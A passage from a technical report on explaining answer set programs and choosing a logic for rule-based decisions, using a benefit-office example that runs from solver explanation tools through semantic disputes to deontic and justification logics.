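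The wording is still a little strange, because being a student does not explain why someone isn't excluded. The dual would be correct with c alone. Arias and colleagues include the other condition to avoid redundant search, but it also shows readers why the child matters. "No evidence" is also too weak, because the file contains a fact that rules out the exclusion.

The other methods give the exclusion varying amounts of attention.

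| Method | What it reports about the exclusion in variant C |
|---|---|
| Support graphs (xclingo) | Nothing |
| Causal graphs | Assumed not to apply |
| Minimal assumption sets (xASP2) | Doesn't apply; no reason given |
| Offline justifications | Doesn't apply, because she cares for a child |
| Argumentation-based justifications (LABAS) | An objection, which the child defeats |
| Goal-directed proof trees (s(CASP)) | Doesn't apply, because she is a student and cares for a child |

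Causal graphs record chains of causes. In their algebra, multiplication combines joint causes and addition combines alternative ones. If Suzy pulls a trigger and Billy dies, the graph shows the explosion, the bullet and the wound in between. Like support graphs, causal graphs don't explain why something is absent.

Offline justifications mark every atom as true or false and explain why. Explaining a false atom requires a failed condition in each rule that could have produced it. Only one rule could produce ab, and its condition "not c" fails because c is true.

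LABAS treats derivations as arguments. The argument for the allowance relies on "not ab", so the argument that she is a student without a child can attack it. The fact that she has a child defeats that attack. This resembles an appeal hearing and is probably the easiest format for a lawyer to follow. However, the finished graph omits the facts behind a defeated argument, so it no longer shows that she is a student.

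xASP2, which Alviano, Trieu and colleagues (2023) present in *Explanations for Answer Set Programming*, separates what is settled from what the solver had to guess. It works out which atoms are false without any guessing, and then looks for the smallest set of further atoms that it must assume false to rebuild the answer set. In variant C, ab is already false before any guess, so xASP2 doesn't explain it further. The method is more useful for the woman who could have either the allowance or the grant. If the program prints the answer set with the allowance, xASP2 shows that this rests on assuming she doesn't get the grant, and an official can see that no fact about her settled the choice.

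UCOREXPLAIN works more like a proof by contradiction. It gives each rule a switch, requires the atom in question to be false, and searches for a set of switched-on rules that lead to a contradiction through simple steps. Users can specify which rules they prefer to see in the explanation.

A correct explanation may still leave out something the applicant needs to know. When a "not" condition holds for two reasons, s(CASP) normally prints only one. An applicant who isn't a student and has a child would read that nothing shows she is a student. She wouldn't learn that she would keep the allowance if she enrolled, because she has a child.

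### Refusals, contrasts and missing solutions

People mostly demand reasons when they are refused something. In variant B, the refused allowance is an atom missing from the answer set, and xclingo can explain only atoms that are present. A drafter could add a rule that derives "refused" from ab, but the support graph would then show only her studies and leave out the fact that no child is on file.

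The explanation graphs in *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (2008), which underlie offline justifications, can also show why an atom is false. In variant B, e is false because ab is true, and ab is true because s is on file and nothing yields c. A letter based on this explanation can mention both her studies and the lack of any record of a child.

She may instead ask why the office excluded her rather than paying her. For such questions, Eiter and colleagues describe a 2023 method that looks for a program as similar as possible to the real one but with the outcome the person expected. The method may remove rules or add facts from a list of permitted assumptions. In their Bremen donkey example, they add a rule that bars donkeys over 21 from music. The explanation for the donkey's sale includes the rules that led to it and the fact that, without the age limit, the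 donkey could have been a musician.

The explanation depends heavily on the list of permitted assumptions. If the list includes "cares for a child", the method can add c in variant B, and the student learns that caring for a child would have changed the decision. If the list is empty and the facts are fixed, the method can only delete the exclusion rule, which amounts to explaining that she would have been paid if the law were different.

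A program without any answer set needs another kind of explanation. For example, a faulty program might have one rule that gives the allowance only to people who receive no benefit and another that counts the allowance as a benefit. One approach finds a minimal set of conflicting rules, which here contains both. Another, called stepping, lets the user build the intended solution piece by piece until it fails. Here, adding the allowance forces the user to add "receives a benefit", which removes the support for the allowance.

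These techniques help programmers, but it is unclear how to present their results to anyone else. Sometimes the best explanation is a pattern that none of the rules mentions. For example, a map-colouring problem with three colours has no solution if four regions all border each other. Pointing out those four regions would explain the failure, but Eiter and colleagues know of no way to derive such explanations.

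Progress on this problem would also help answer other questions, because many of them reduce to it. To explain why an atom is in every answer set, we can add a constraint that forbids the atom and explain why no answer set remains. To explain why a solution is the best one, we can require a better one and explain why none exists. No current method answers this last question directly.

For questions about a program's general behaviour, s(CASP) has an advantage because it keeps variables in its answers. In one example, Bob goes to the opera or stays at home, and always stays at home on Mondays. For a query about when he can go, s(CASP) returns "any day except Monday" with one proof, while an ordinary solver that considers each of the seven days separately returns 64 answer sets. Why-not provenance computes which changes to a program would make an atom true or false. But no method yet explains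 why an atom appears in one group of answer sets and not in others, or why a program has so many or so few solutions.

### What the tools can't do

There are more methods than working tools, and each tool supports only part of the language. An office could soon run into this limit if the drafter defines low income by adding up an applicant's wages, because the program then needs an aggregate, such as a sum. Of the tools that explain why an atom is in an answer set, only xASP2 supports aggregates. s(CASP), which gives the fullest account of the exclusion, doesn't. The survey lists only a debugging tool for preferences among solutions.

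Explanations can also be too large. Alviano and colleagues tested xASP2 on a commercial program with 420 rules and 651 facts, which unexpectedly had two answer sets instead of one. The tool took about 15 seconds to explain an atom that shouldn't have been there. The explanation used only 30 of the rules and 11 of the facts, and only one step was an assumption. This greatly helps a programmer looking for a mistake, but the graph still had 65 nodes, far too many for a letter.

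Justification theory defines the meaning of a program through explanations from the start. A fact counts as supported if it has a graph of reasons in which every branch passes a given test. Marynissen (2019), in *Extensions to Justification Theory*, proposes the theory for taxes, permits and similar decisions, because in law "a correct conclusion without a justification is frequently useless". It can also be used to identify questions that no longer matter, so that the system can skip them. In 2019 the theory still lacked variables and a way to express obligations.

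### Proofs that cover every answer set

A graph for one answer set doesn't show that an applicant is certainly entitled, since another answer set might leave the allowance out. Eiter and Geibinger's sequent calculus provides proofs about all of them. They set three requirements for such a system:

- Its rules should be local and express simple ideas about meaning.
- It should support the commonly used features of the language.
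- Its proofs should be concise and interpretable.

A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ means that every equilibrium model of Γ satisfies at least one formula in Δ. A proof starts from two kinds of axiom. The first kind has the same formula on both sides. The second kind, which expresses default negation, has only atoms on the left and contains ¬p on the right for some atom p that isn't on the left.

To use a rule "if φ then ψ", a proof needs two parts. One replaces the rule with ψ and must reach the goal or ¬φ. The other leaves the rule out and must reach the goal or φ. Let A be the allowance rule, l ∧ ¬ab → e, and X the exclusion rule, s ∧ ¬c → ab. In variant C, the calculus proves e as follows:

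1. l, s, c, ab, A ⇒ e, c (c is on both sides)
2. l, s, c, ab, A, s ∧ ¬c ⇒ e (from 1, moving c to the left as ¬c)
3. l, s, c, ab, A ⇒ e, ¬(s ∧ ¬c) (from 2)
4. l, s, c, e ⇒ e, ¬(l ∧ ¬ab) (e is on both sides)
5. l, s, c ⇒ e, l (l is on both sides)
6. l, s, c ⇒ e, ¬ab (only atoms on the left, and ab is not one of them)
7. l, s, c ⇒ e, l ∧ ¬ab (from 5 and 6)
8. l, s, c, A ⇒ e (from 4 and 7, using A)
9. l, s, c, A, X ⇒ e (from 3 and 8, using X)

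Lines 1 to 3 show that the exclusion's condition fails because she has a child. Lines 4 to 8 show that without the exclusion rule, her low income is enough. In words, the explanation is, "The exclusion applies only to students without a child, and you have one. Nothing else excludes you, and your income is low."

Circular rules require an addition to the calculus. Suppose everyone on a register gets a card, everyone with a card is on the register, and the file contains nothing else. The only answer set is empty, because neither fact has any support except the other. But the basic rules of the calculus can't rule out the set that contains both. A proof has to show that this set isn't stable, meaning that some formula does not follow from it in here-and-there logic. An ordinary calculus can only prove that a formula does follow, so Eiter and Geibinger add one rule that uses a separate calculus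 for non-entailment.

Programs without such loops, including the allowance rules, need only the basic rules. For programs that have them, the researchers also showed how to avoid the second calculus by using cautious monotony. They had to restrict this property to formulas of a simple form, because answer sets don't satisfy it in general.

Eiter and Geibinger see these proofs as a framework from which people can derive explanations. They don't claim that the proofs are already accessible, and they leave the translation into ordinary language for later work. Since two rules take nine lines, the translation will probably have to shorten the proofs considerably.

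### Tests with users

Very few researchers have tested whether people understand these explanations. The survey reports results from one experiment, in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026). Participants classified invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti, for instance by whether a cactus grows slowly. For each kind, they saw two examples with an explanation based on xclingo's output, then judged six new cases without one.

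Each participant received one of four versions of the explanations at random. One was complete, one merged details that lead to the same result (such as "water or mud" for two habitats), one removed irrelevant details, and one did both. Merging details made people significantly more accurate, and removing irrelevant ones made people significantly faster.

This is encouraging, but a benefit office should be careful about removing details. Saribatur and colleagues count a detail as irrelevant if it makes no difference among a given set of cases. Every applicant in variants A to C has a low income, so by this standard the office could drop income from its letters. A student with a child would then read that she gets the allowance because of her child, and might not realise that a pay rise could end it.

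The experiment also left out default negation, the hardest part of these explanations. Because xclingo doesn't explain it, the researchers wrote the negative conditions as explicit facts. An office therefore can't tell from the results whether applicants understand "we have no record that you care for a child", or whether they realise they can respond by sending a birth certificate.

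## A dispute over circular justification in answer set programming

A tool that explains an answer set doesn't help if people disagree about whether it is an answer set. People agree about simple rules such as the allowance program, but when conditions contain double negations or "or", two camps get different results from the same program. Pearce, Cabalar and their colleagues defend equilibrium logic, while Shen and Eiter check each condition by classical logic. Both camps want principles to decide the matter, and both accept that no conclusion may support itself, so their dispute is a good test of whether stated principles can settle a choice of logic.

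### Well-supportedness

In 1994 François Fages defined a property that excludes sets like {card, register}, in which a card and a place on the register have only each other for support. A set M is well-supported if its atoms have an order in which every atom p in M has a rule that

- concludes p,
- has only conditions that are true in M, and
- uses only atoms earlier than p as its positive conditions.

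Conditions with "not" need no place in the order, because M already determines whether they hold. In variant A, l comes before e, and "not ab" is an assumption. A set without such an order has a "circular justification", which this report calls a circular explanation. Fages proved that if every rule has one atom as its conclusion and every condition is an atom or an atom preceded by "not", the well-supported models of a program are exactly its answer sets.

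His definition doesn't cover a condition such as "not not p". If this is an assumption, as "not p" is, then M determines its truth in advance. If it is another way of writing p, then p must come before itself in the order, which is impossible.

### Three programs

Let p stand for "the office pays her".

- **Double-negation program:** p ← not not p. ("Pay her if she isn't going unpaid.")
- **Two-rule program:** p ← not not p, and p ← not p. ("Pay her if she isn't going unpaid. Pay her if she is.")
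- **Excluded-middle program:** p ← p or not p. ("Pay her whether or not we pay her.")

A drafter can write programs like these by accident. Shen and Eiter give an example with a sum. In a version set in a benefits office, the office pays a supplement of 2 if a person's benefits total less than 2, or if they total at least 2. The total includes the supplement, and the person has no other benefits. The total is then below 2 exactly when the person doesn't get the supplement, so the rule amounts to the excluded-middle program.

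Equilibrium logic accepts a set T if no smaller "here" world is compatible with T as the world "there". The FLP semantics, named after Faber, Leone and Pfeifer, uses a different reduct, which keeps unchanged every rule whose condition is true in the guessed set M. It accepts M if no smaller set satisfies these rules classically.

Shen and Eiter's *rational answer sets* (2025) add a construction in levels. For rules that conclude a single atom, it works like this:

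1. Guess a model M, and assume that every atom outside M is false.
2. Apply each rule whose condition follows classically from these assumptions and the conclusions reached so far.
3. Repeat until nothing new appears. M is well-supported if the conclusions now include every atom in M.
4. Accept M if it is well-supported and no smaller model is.

| Program | Equilibrium logic | FLP | Rational answer sets |
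|---|---|---|---|
| Double-negation | ∅ and {p} | ∅ | ∅ |
| Two-rule | {p} | None | None |
| Excluded-middle | None | {p} | {p} |

In equilibrium logic, the guess {p} makes "not not p" true "here" as well as "there". The rule p ← not not p then requires p "here", so no smaller "here" world satisfies it and {p} is an answer set. In the excluded-middle program, neither p nor "not p" is true in an empty "here" world, so the rule doesn't apply in that world. The empty world therefore satisfies the program, and {p} is not an answer set.

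Under the rational semantics, the guess {p} leaves no atoms to assume false, so the construction starts with no assumptions. The excluded-middle rule applies immediately because "p or not p" is classically true without any assumptions, but "not not p" is classically equivalent to p, which can't be derived without them.

FLP matches the rational semantics here but can allow circular justification in other programs. One such program, simplified from an example in Shen and Eiter's paper, has the rules a ← (not a or b) and b ← a. The set {a, b} is an answer set under FLP, although a and b depend on each other. Both sides of the dispute reject this set.

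Most people would probably expect her to be paid under both the two-rule program and the excluded-middle program, since each covers both possibilities. Classical logic yields p in both programs, but each camp's semantics yields it in only one.

### Pearce's arguments

Pearce finds nothing circular in the two-rule program, because p has a short constructive proof:

1. Suppose not p. Then p ← not p yields p, a contradiction. So not not p.
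2. From not not p, the rule p ← not not p yields p.

Neither step uses a default. Pearce also reaches p by cases. The two rules together should give p ← (not p or not not p), whose condition is always true in both classical logic and here-and-there logic (HT). Reasoning by cases holds even in much weaker systems, such as minimal logic and the relevance logic R. Pearce therefore calls the FLP approach incoherent, because it uses one kind of logic to check a rule's condition and another to derive a third rule from two others.

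This objection matters to drafters. Under the rational semantics, she is paid if the drafter writes the single rule p ← (not p or not not p), but gets nothing if the drafter splits it into two rules. That is hard to reconcile with Gelfond's criterion of stability under rewording.

Pearce's argument about the double-negation program is weaker. The program is equivalent in HT to "p or not p", and Pearce adds that no one in the field denies that this formula has the answer set {p}. But {p} is not an answer set under Shen and Eiter's 2025 definition. They distinguish the classical "or" from a bar, |, which separates alternatives in a rule's conclusion. With the classical "or", the formula is a tautology and gives no support to p. With the bar, {p} is well-supported, but it is excluded because the smaller set ∅ is well-supported too. Someone who wants to allow answer sets both with and without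 p has to write an explicit choice rule instead.

The distinction also answers his argument about the excluded-middle program. He points out that adding "p or not p" to a program can create an answer set, as in the example of forms Q and R, and asks why anyone would call such a formula a tautology. Under the rational semantics, adding it with the bar creates the second answer set, but adding it with the classical "or" changes nothing. This is consistent, but drafters have to learn two kinds of "or".

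### Rules as steps

Shen and Eiter hold that a rule is not a material implication. Classically, ¬p → p entails p, but the rule p ← not p has no answer set by itself, so p can't be derived from it. In their view, a rule yields its conclusion only after its condition has been established at a lower level, so Pearce can't rewrite the rules by logical laws and then reason from the result.

The reply doesn't fully answer his argument, because the conditional of HT isn't material either and also blocks the step from p ← not p to p. Shen and Eiter even accept something close to line 1 of his proof. They remark that a rule of this form amounts to a constraint, which rules out every answer set without p. They reject line 2 because a constraint can exclude solutions but, in their view, gives no support to p, and the other rule is only "p if p".

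The disagreement is therefore about whether "we can't leave her unpaid" can justify paying her when the office has no other reason to. For a payment, this seems a good reason, because if the rules forbid leaving her unpaid, the office has to pay her.

Shen and Eiter's result is more natural for the excluded-middle program, where a supplement for totals below 2 or for totals of 2 or more should go to everyone. But it depends on keeping both bands in one rule. If the drafter splits them into p ← p and p ← not p, the program has no answer set under either side's semantics.

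### Giving a condition a name

Programmers can give a long condition a name and use it elsewhere, just as statutes often define a term in one section and use it in another. Cabalar and colleagues describe a programmer whose program should find a round trip through a graph but finds none. The programmer names the condition "these two points are not connected", checks which pairs meet it, and discovers a missing edge.

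Suppose we replace some or all occurrences of a formula φ in the conditions of a program with a new atom a, and add the rule a ← φ. A semantics has *atom definability* if the new program is always strongly equivalent to the old one, apart from a itself.

Suppose the office defines "going unpaid" (a) by the rule a ← not p and uses the new term in the three programs.

| Program, with a ← not p added | Answer sets in both camps, leaving out a | Change for equilibrium logic | Change for rational answer sets |
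|---|---|---|---|
| p ← not a | ∅ and {p} | None | Gains {p} |
| p ← not a; p ← not p | {p} | None | Gains {p} |
| p ← p or a | None | None | Loses {p} |

With the definition added, the two camps agree on every program. The definition changes nothing in equilibrium logic, but it changes all three results under the rational semantics. There, a woman who gets no decision from the two-rule program would be paid if the drafter merely defined a term. Shen and Eiter could reply that a is more than a name, because their principles let a reasoner assume an atom false by default but not a formula. That reply is coherent, but it means accepting that adding a definition can change a program's results.

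Cabalar and colleagues connect this property with well-supportedness. Their general definition leaves open which logic is used to check whether earlier atoms and assumptions entail a condition, and which kinds of negated statement M may settle in advance.

| Logic for checking conditions | What M may settle | Resulting semantics | Atom definability | Does the order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
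| Classical | "not p" | An earlier semantics by Shen, Eiter and others (2014) | No | Yes |
| Classical | "not p" and "not not p" | Clark's completion | Yes | No |
| Any from intuitionistic logic to HT | "not p" and "not not p" | Equilibrium logic | Yes | Yes |

Clark's completion requires only that each true atom have a rule whose condition is true, so it accepts card and register justifying each other. In the classical case, the assumptions determine every atom, so the order has no effect. Equilibrium logic is the only semantics in the table with both atom definability and an order that matters. This is the theorem behind Pearce's hope that properties could single out one logic.

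The theorem covers only logics from intuitionistic to classical, which excludes others such as relevance logics. It also covers only rules that conclude a single atom and have no "if" inside their conditions. Outside this class of rules, equilibrium logic can lose atom definability too. For example, the formulas (p → q) → p and p → q have the answer set {p, q}, but replacing the leftmost p with a and adding p → a leaves no answer set.

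The dispute depends on whether M may settle "not not p". Cabalar and colleagues see no reason in advance to restrict assumptions to negated atoms. For Shen and Eiter, though, assuming "not not p" means assuming p, which is the circle they want to exclude. If M may settle only "not p", no logic in the range has atom definability. The theorem therefore shows that atom definability is lost under Shen and Eiter's stricter order, but it doesn't refute their position. For an office that applies statutes full of defined terms, that loss looks too great.

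### Must an answer set be minimal?

The camps also disagree about rules that offer alternatives. The following program, adapted from Shen and Eiter, concerns a complaint to the office. The symbol ⊥ means "false", so the last rule is a constraint that forbids any answer set without travel costs.

- interview | letter
- letter ← interview
- costs ← interview
- ⊥ ← not costs

Standard answer set programming, which equilibrium logic agrees with here, finds no answer set. Without the constraint, the only one is {letter}, and the constraint removes it. Shen and Eiter expect {interview, letter, costs}. If the office chooses the interview, the letter and the costs follow, and the constraint holds. This set violates four properties that other researchers have proposed as requirements:

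- **Minimal models:** no smaller set may satisfy all the rules. But {letter, costs} does.
- **Constraint monotonicity:** adding a constraint may remove answer sets but never create one. Here it creates one.
- **Foundedness:** no answer set may contain an unfounded set, meaning a group of atoms without outside support. A rule gives a group outside support if it concludes an atom in the group, its condition is true and doesn't rely on the group, and it offers no true alternative outside the group. Interview and costs form an unfounded set, because the rule for costs relies on the interview and the rule for the interview also offers the letter, which is true.
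- **Epistemic splitting:** if one part of a program refers to another only through what is *known*, one can solve the other part first and then query the result. If the constraint says that the costs must be known, solving the other three rules first yields only {letter}, which fails the query.

Shen and Eiter noted in 2020 that any semantics with epistemic splitting also satisfies constraint monotonicity for constraints about knowledge, so rejecting this monotonicity means rejecting epistemic splitting too.

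The objection to minimal models is persuasive in this case. The smaller set {letter, costs} includes travel costs that no rule grants, so it is a strange reason to exclude a set in which a rule supports every atom. Constraint monotonicity is harder to give up, because it lets an auditor add a check to a program without producing new decisions.

Shen and Eiter also give an example whose right answer doesn't depend on intuitions about rules. A holding company wants to sell subsidiaries but must still be able to make two goods. Subsidiaries 1 and 2 can each make the first good, and 1 and 3 can each make the second. Company strategy adds three requirements: keeping 2 and 3 means keeping 1, keeping 3 means keeping 2, and keeping 1 without 2 means keeping 3. By the definition of the problem, the only solution is to keep 1 and 2. Shen and Eiter's program for it has no answer set under the standard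 semantics, but their own semantics gives the solution. This is better evidence than an abstract program, though a defender of the standard semantics could blame Shen and Eiter's encoding of the problem.

### The refined principles

Gelfond's principle of believing nothing one isn't forced to believe comes from a 2008 proposal, which also requires an answer set to satisfy all the rules. Shen and Eiter keep the requirement about the rules and replace the principle about belief with three others:

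- Assume that each atom is false unless this leads to inconsistency.
- In programs about knowledge, assume that there is no evidence for a statement unless this leads to inconsistency.
- Accept only well-supported answer sets.

They then judge existing semantics by these principles. The original semantics for simple rules satisfies them fully. The standard semantics for rules with alternatives produces only acceptable answer sets but misses some, such as the one in the complaint program. FLP and equilibrium logic can produce unacceptable answer sets.

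Shen and Eiter's own determining-inference semantics of 2019 also fails. It selects one true alternative from each rule that has alternatives, treats the result as a program without alternatives, and keeps the smallest sets that can arise this way. But it must make the same selection for all rules with the same list of alternatives, which excludes some expected answer sets and lets in others. The 2025 version selects independently for each rule.

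The principles count against their authors' earlier work, so they are clearly more than a defence of it. They are less useful as a neutral test of equilibrium logic. The example of an unacceptable answer set under that logic is {p} in the two-rule program, and {p} fails only because Shen and Eiter read "not not p" as p. Pearce's camp rejects this reading, so calling {p} unacceptable mostly restates the disagreement.

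The camps disagree less about alternatives than their arguments suggest. *Comparing Non-minimal Semantics for Disjunction in Answer Set Programming* (Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) studies four semantics that don't require minimal models and illustrates them with the rules "a or b" and "a or c".

| Semantics | Accepted sets |
|---|---|
| Standard answer sets | {a}, {b, c} |
| Forks, justified models, relaxed determining inference | {a}, {b, c}, {a, b}, {a, c} |
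| Strongly supported models | {a}, {b, c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, b, c} |

Forks use a special connective for alternatives. Justified models are the sets that have a support graph without cycles, the kind of graph xclingo prints. Aguado and colleagues prove that these two approaches agree with determining inference, provided that each rule selects independently and no final step discards the larger sets. The strongly supported models also include {a, b, c}, although two rules can't account for three atoms.

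This agreement is significant because Cabalar is among those who defend equilibrium logic. When he and Muñiz looked for sets that have a step-by-step explanation, they arrived at the sets that Shen and Eiter consider before discarding the larger ones. In the complaint program, these include {interview, letter, costs}. Checking whether any such set exists is also easier than under the standard semantics, by one level of the usual complexity hierarchy. However, Aguado and colleagues interpret double negation as in equilibrium logic, so their result does not affect the argument about p.

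### What to tell the applicant

If the woman asks why the office did or didn't conclude p, the two camps would support different letters.

| Program | Equilibrium logic | Shen and Eiter |
|---|---|---|
| Double-negation | "Our rules leave it open whether we pay you, and we chose to." | "We don't pay you. The only rule that could applies only to people we already pay." |
| Two-rule | "Our rules don't allow us to leave you unpaid, so we pay you." | "We can't decide. Our rules forbid leaving you unpaid but give no ground for paying you." |
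| Excluded-middle | "We can't decide. The rule could support paying you only if we already paid you." | "We pay you, because the rule applies whatever the facts are." |

In both letters that grant payment without a free choice, the office gives her a reason she can follow. The two letters in which it says "we can't decide" leave her nothing to contest, and she could fairly answer that the rules cover both possibilities. The office can honestly send the double-negation letter from equilibrium logic only if someone there was entitled to choose.

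A complainant who gets an interview needs more than the order in which the atoms were derived, because the rule behind the interview equally allowed a letter alone. The office should add, "You have to receive travel costs, and only people with an interview receive them."

In all three programs about p, the condition for paying her refers to whether the office pays her. A computer can find such rules before anyone applies them, and the office can send them back to the drafter. The office can also allow only rules that conclude one atom from atoms and atoms negated once, since both sides of the dispute give the same answers for these. The drafter would then have to decide what each double negation was meant to express.

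## What the language must be able to express

Suppose the rules also require the office to pay an entitled applicant by the first of the month (p). In propositional logic, a drafter can only write this as e → p. If the office pays late, the records e and ¬p are both correct, but together they contradict the rule, so by explosion everything follows. The contradiction arises because propositional logic can't express a rule that people can break.

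This brings in expressive need, the last of the grounds that Pearce gives for choosing a logic. A program can't give an applicant a reason that its language can't state. Propositional logic has trouble with several kinds of sentence that an office needs:

| Sentence | Nearest propositional version | Logic that can express it |
|---|---|---|
| "We must pay her by the first of the month." | e → p, which a late payment contradicts | Deontic logic |
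| "She doesn't know why we refused her." | One letter, with no link to the decision | Epistemic logic |
| "We would have paid her if she had cared for a child." | c → e, which is true of anyone without a child | Counterfactual logic |
| "This payslip is our reason for thinking her income is low." | l, without the payslip | Justification logic |

### Obligation

Deontic logic adds an operator O, "it is obligatory that". In the standard system, called KD, Op is true if p is true in every acceptable world. The actual world need not be acceptable, so Op and ¬p are consistent, and a late payment no longer contradicts the rule. In KD, obligations also never conflict, and if p entails q, then Op entails Oq.

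However, rules about what to do after a violation cause trouble. In *Deontic Explanations*, van der Torre (2022) sets out a well-known example by James Forrester, in which k means that Smith kills Jones and g that he does so gently:

1. O¬k (premise: he must not kill)
2. k → Og (premise: if he kills, he must do it gently)
3. k (premise)
4. Og (from lines 2 and 3)
5. Ok (from line 4, because killing gently entails killing)

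Line 5 conflicts with line 1, so the premises are inconsistent. An office with the rule "Never pay late, but if you do, pay within a week" would get the same result once it was late. It would be obliged to pay late but within a week, which entails paying late, so it would have an obligation to pay late.

Writing line 2 as O(k → g) avoids the contradiction but makes the rule useless, because in KD it already follows from O¬k, as does O(k → ¬g), the duty to kill violently if at all. More generally, rules that are consistent in ordinary language often become inconsistent in systems like KD, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, found no consensus on a solution. He argues that O should apply to commands rather than descriptions of actions, which would make Forrester's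 argument badly formulated. But he leaves open how commands can take part in valid arguments, which would have to be specified for a program.

Lennart Åqvist's systems use a conditional operator instead. O(q/p) means that q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. The best worlds contain no killing, and in the best worlds where there is a killing, it is gentle, so both of Forrester's rules can hold.

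Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent, in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist’s Systems* (2025), build explanations on three of these systems, E, F and G. A minimal explanation of an obligation is again a set of premises with nothing superfluous, and the complete explanation joins all the minimal ones with "or". They apply this to a case from European data protection law:

- A company must process personal data lawfully.
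- If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
- If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep them, because of a contract.
- It has processed some data unlawfully.

The company should clearly erase those data, and the explanation should cite the second rule and the last line. But in Åqvist's systems, Oq doesn't follow from O(q/p) and p unless p is settled, meaning true in every possible world. If the drafter enters the unlawful processing as settled, the duty to erase the data follows. The duty to keep them also follows, because the company was obliged to act lawfully and lawful processing brings a duty to keep the data. In F and G the premises are then inconsistent, so every obligation follows and has an "explanation". In E the premises are consistent, but every unconditional obligation still follows.

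Ciabattoni and colleagues therefore add an operator for duties that a fact has triggered. The duty to erase holds in this sense if the conditional rule holds, the processing was in fact unlawful, it could have been lawful, and the company is able both to comply and to disobey. The operator carries the triggering fact as a subscript, so the statement of the duty includes part of its explanation. The duty to keep the data remains only as the duty that would ideally have applied, and it no longer conflicts with the duty to erase.

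Ciabattoni and colleagues' method can also reveal a ground that no rule mentions. Germany introduced a motorway toll together with an equal tax benefit for owners of cars registered in Germany. Austria complained, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice found indirect discrimination by nationality. Ciabattoni and colleagues formalise the two rules and add that people with cars registered in Germany are normally German, while other car owners normally aren't, so non-German users have to pay and German users don't. The program can then answer "why must I pay when others needn't?" with "because you are not German", although neither rule refers to nationality.

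### Violations and exceptions

An office also has to distinguish breaking a rule from falling under an exception to it. In van der Torre's example of holiday cottage regulations, there must be no fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence does not break the rule against fences. An inland owner with a white fence obeys the rule about colour but still has to pay the fine for having a fence. Van der Torre records a violation of rule n as V(n) and an exception to it as Ab(n).

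Answer set programs can blur the distinction between a violation and an exception. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) writes an obligation as a constraint that forbids any answer set in which it is unfulfilled. To avoid contradictions, the paper switches the constraint off in certain circumstances. It uses the same kind of rule for a man who should visit his neighbours but doesn't, which is a violation, and for someone who should not eat with her fingers but is served asparagus, which is an exception. A drafter can name each failure so that the program can report it, as the paper does in a longer example about returning a borrowed car. But the obligation itself is a constraint and not an atom, so tools that explain why an atom is in an answer set can't explain why someone has the obligation.

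### What the applicant knows

An explanation can exist without the applicant knowing it. Lorini (2022), in *Non-Classical Logics for Explanations in AI Systems*, gives the example of Bob, who earns more than €3,000 a month but has no permanent job and is not an EU citizen. A bank's classifier refuses him a loan. Bob knows that a permanent job is always enough, and that the bank refuses everyone who has neither a permanent job nor a salary above €3,000. Two classifiers fit what he knows:

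| Applicant | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | Loan | Loan |
| No permanent job, high salary, EU citizen | Loan | Refusal |
| Anyone else | Refusal | Refusal |

*Logics for Binary-input Classifiers and Their Explanations* (Liu and Lorini, 2022) uses two operators for cases where an agent is unsure which classifier is in use. One means "for every possible input", such as any set of applicant features, and the other means "for every classifier the agent can't rule out". The agent knows an explanation only if it is correct for all of those classifiers.

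Under classifier 1, the minimal set of features that guarantees Bob will be refused is having no permanent job and not being an EU citizen. Under classifier 2, lacking a permanent job is enough. So the refusal has an explanation either way, but Bob doesn't know what it is. If he learns that citizenship sometimes affects the bank's decisions, he can rule out classifier 2 and then knows that his citizenship contributed to the refusal.

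Bob already knew that his job status and citizenship together guarantee a refusal, because this holds under both classifiers. He didn't know whether his citizenship mattered at all, and he would need to know this to complain of discrimination. A bank that shows only that an explanation exists has therefore not given him the information he needs.

Lorini also sketches a deontic extension that ranks the possible classifiers from worse to better. The extended language can express that the classifier *ought* to be free of bias, which neither an epistemic nor a deontic operator can express alone.

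### What would have changed the decision

Bob does know that he would have got the loan with a permanent job, because both classifiers agree on this. The material conditional can't express such knowledge. In variant B, c → e and c → ¬e are both true simply because the student has no child.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed that "if c were true, e would be" holds if e is true in the closest situations where c is true. Lorini measures closeness by the number of features that differ. In variant B, the closest situation where the student cares for a child differs from her actual one only in that feature, and the office pays her in that situation. So it is true that the office would have paid her if she had cared for a child.

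If the list of features is finite, Lorini can define this conditional in his existing language for classifiers, so a separate operator is only a convenience. For a single feature, counterfactual explanations coincide with contrastive ones. The measure of closeness is harder to defend because it treats every feature as equally easy to change. Leaving a course and becoming responsible for a child each count as one change, and the office would need another reason to suggest either to an applicant.

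### Reasons themselves

A minimal set lists the premises behind a conclusion, but it is not itself a statement in the logic. Justification logic puts reasons into the language. The formula t : F says that t is a reason for F (here t is not the travel refund). Suppose a is a payslip, b is proof that the applicant cares for a child, and r is the rule for applicants with a child:

1. r : (l → (c → e))
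2. a : l
3. b : c
4. (r · a) : (c → e) (from lines 1 and 2)
5. ((r · a) · b) : e (from lines 3 and 4)

The dot means one reason is applied to another. Line 5 states the conclusion together with a record of how the office reached it. If the payslip turns out to be forged, a program can search for every decision whose reason contains a. The drafter can also write ¬(x : s) to state that an anonymous letter x is no reason to believe the applicant is a student, which differs from stating that she is not one. Logicians first developed justification logic for mathematical proofs, where t : F implies F. An office should leave out that principle, because payslips can be false.

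The logic also has a sum, t + u, which is a reason for F if either t or u is. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) points out that a sum records only that some explanation is available, not which one provides the support. Its own system, which uses such reasons in the semantics but not in formulas, therefore gives sums a lower grade. So an applicant who qualifies on two grounds should get both reasons, not just their sum.

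### The price of a stronger language

If more expressive languages can state more reasons, why not choose the most expressive one? Lindström's theorem explains part of the cost. It concerns two properties of first-order logic:

- **Compactness**, in its version for contradictions: if a countable set of sentences has no model, some finite part of it has no model either.
- **The Löwenheim–Skolem property:** if a sentence has an infinite model, it also has a countable one, whose members one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

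Lindström proved that no logic stronger than first-order logic has both, given some mild conditions such as having negation. In outline, the proof goes like this:

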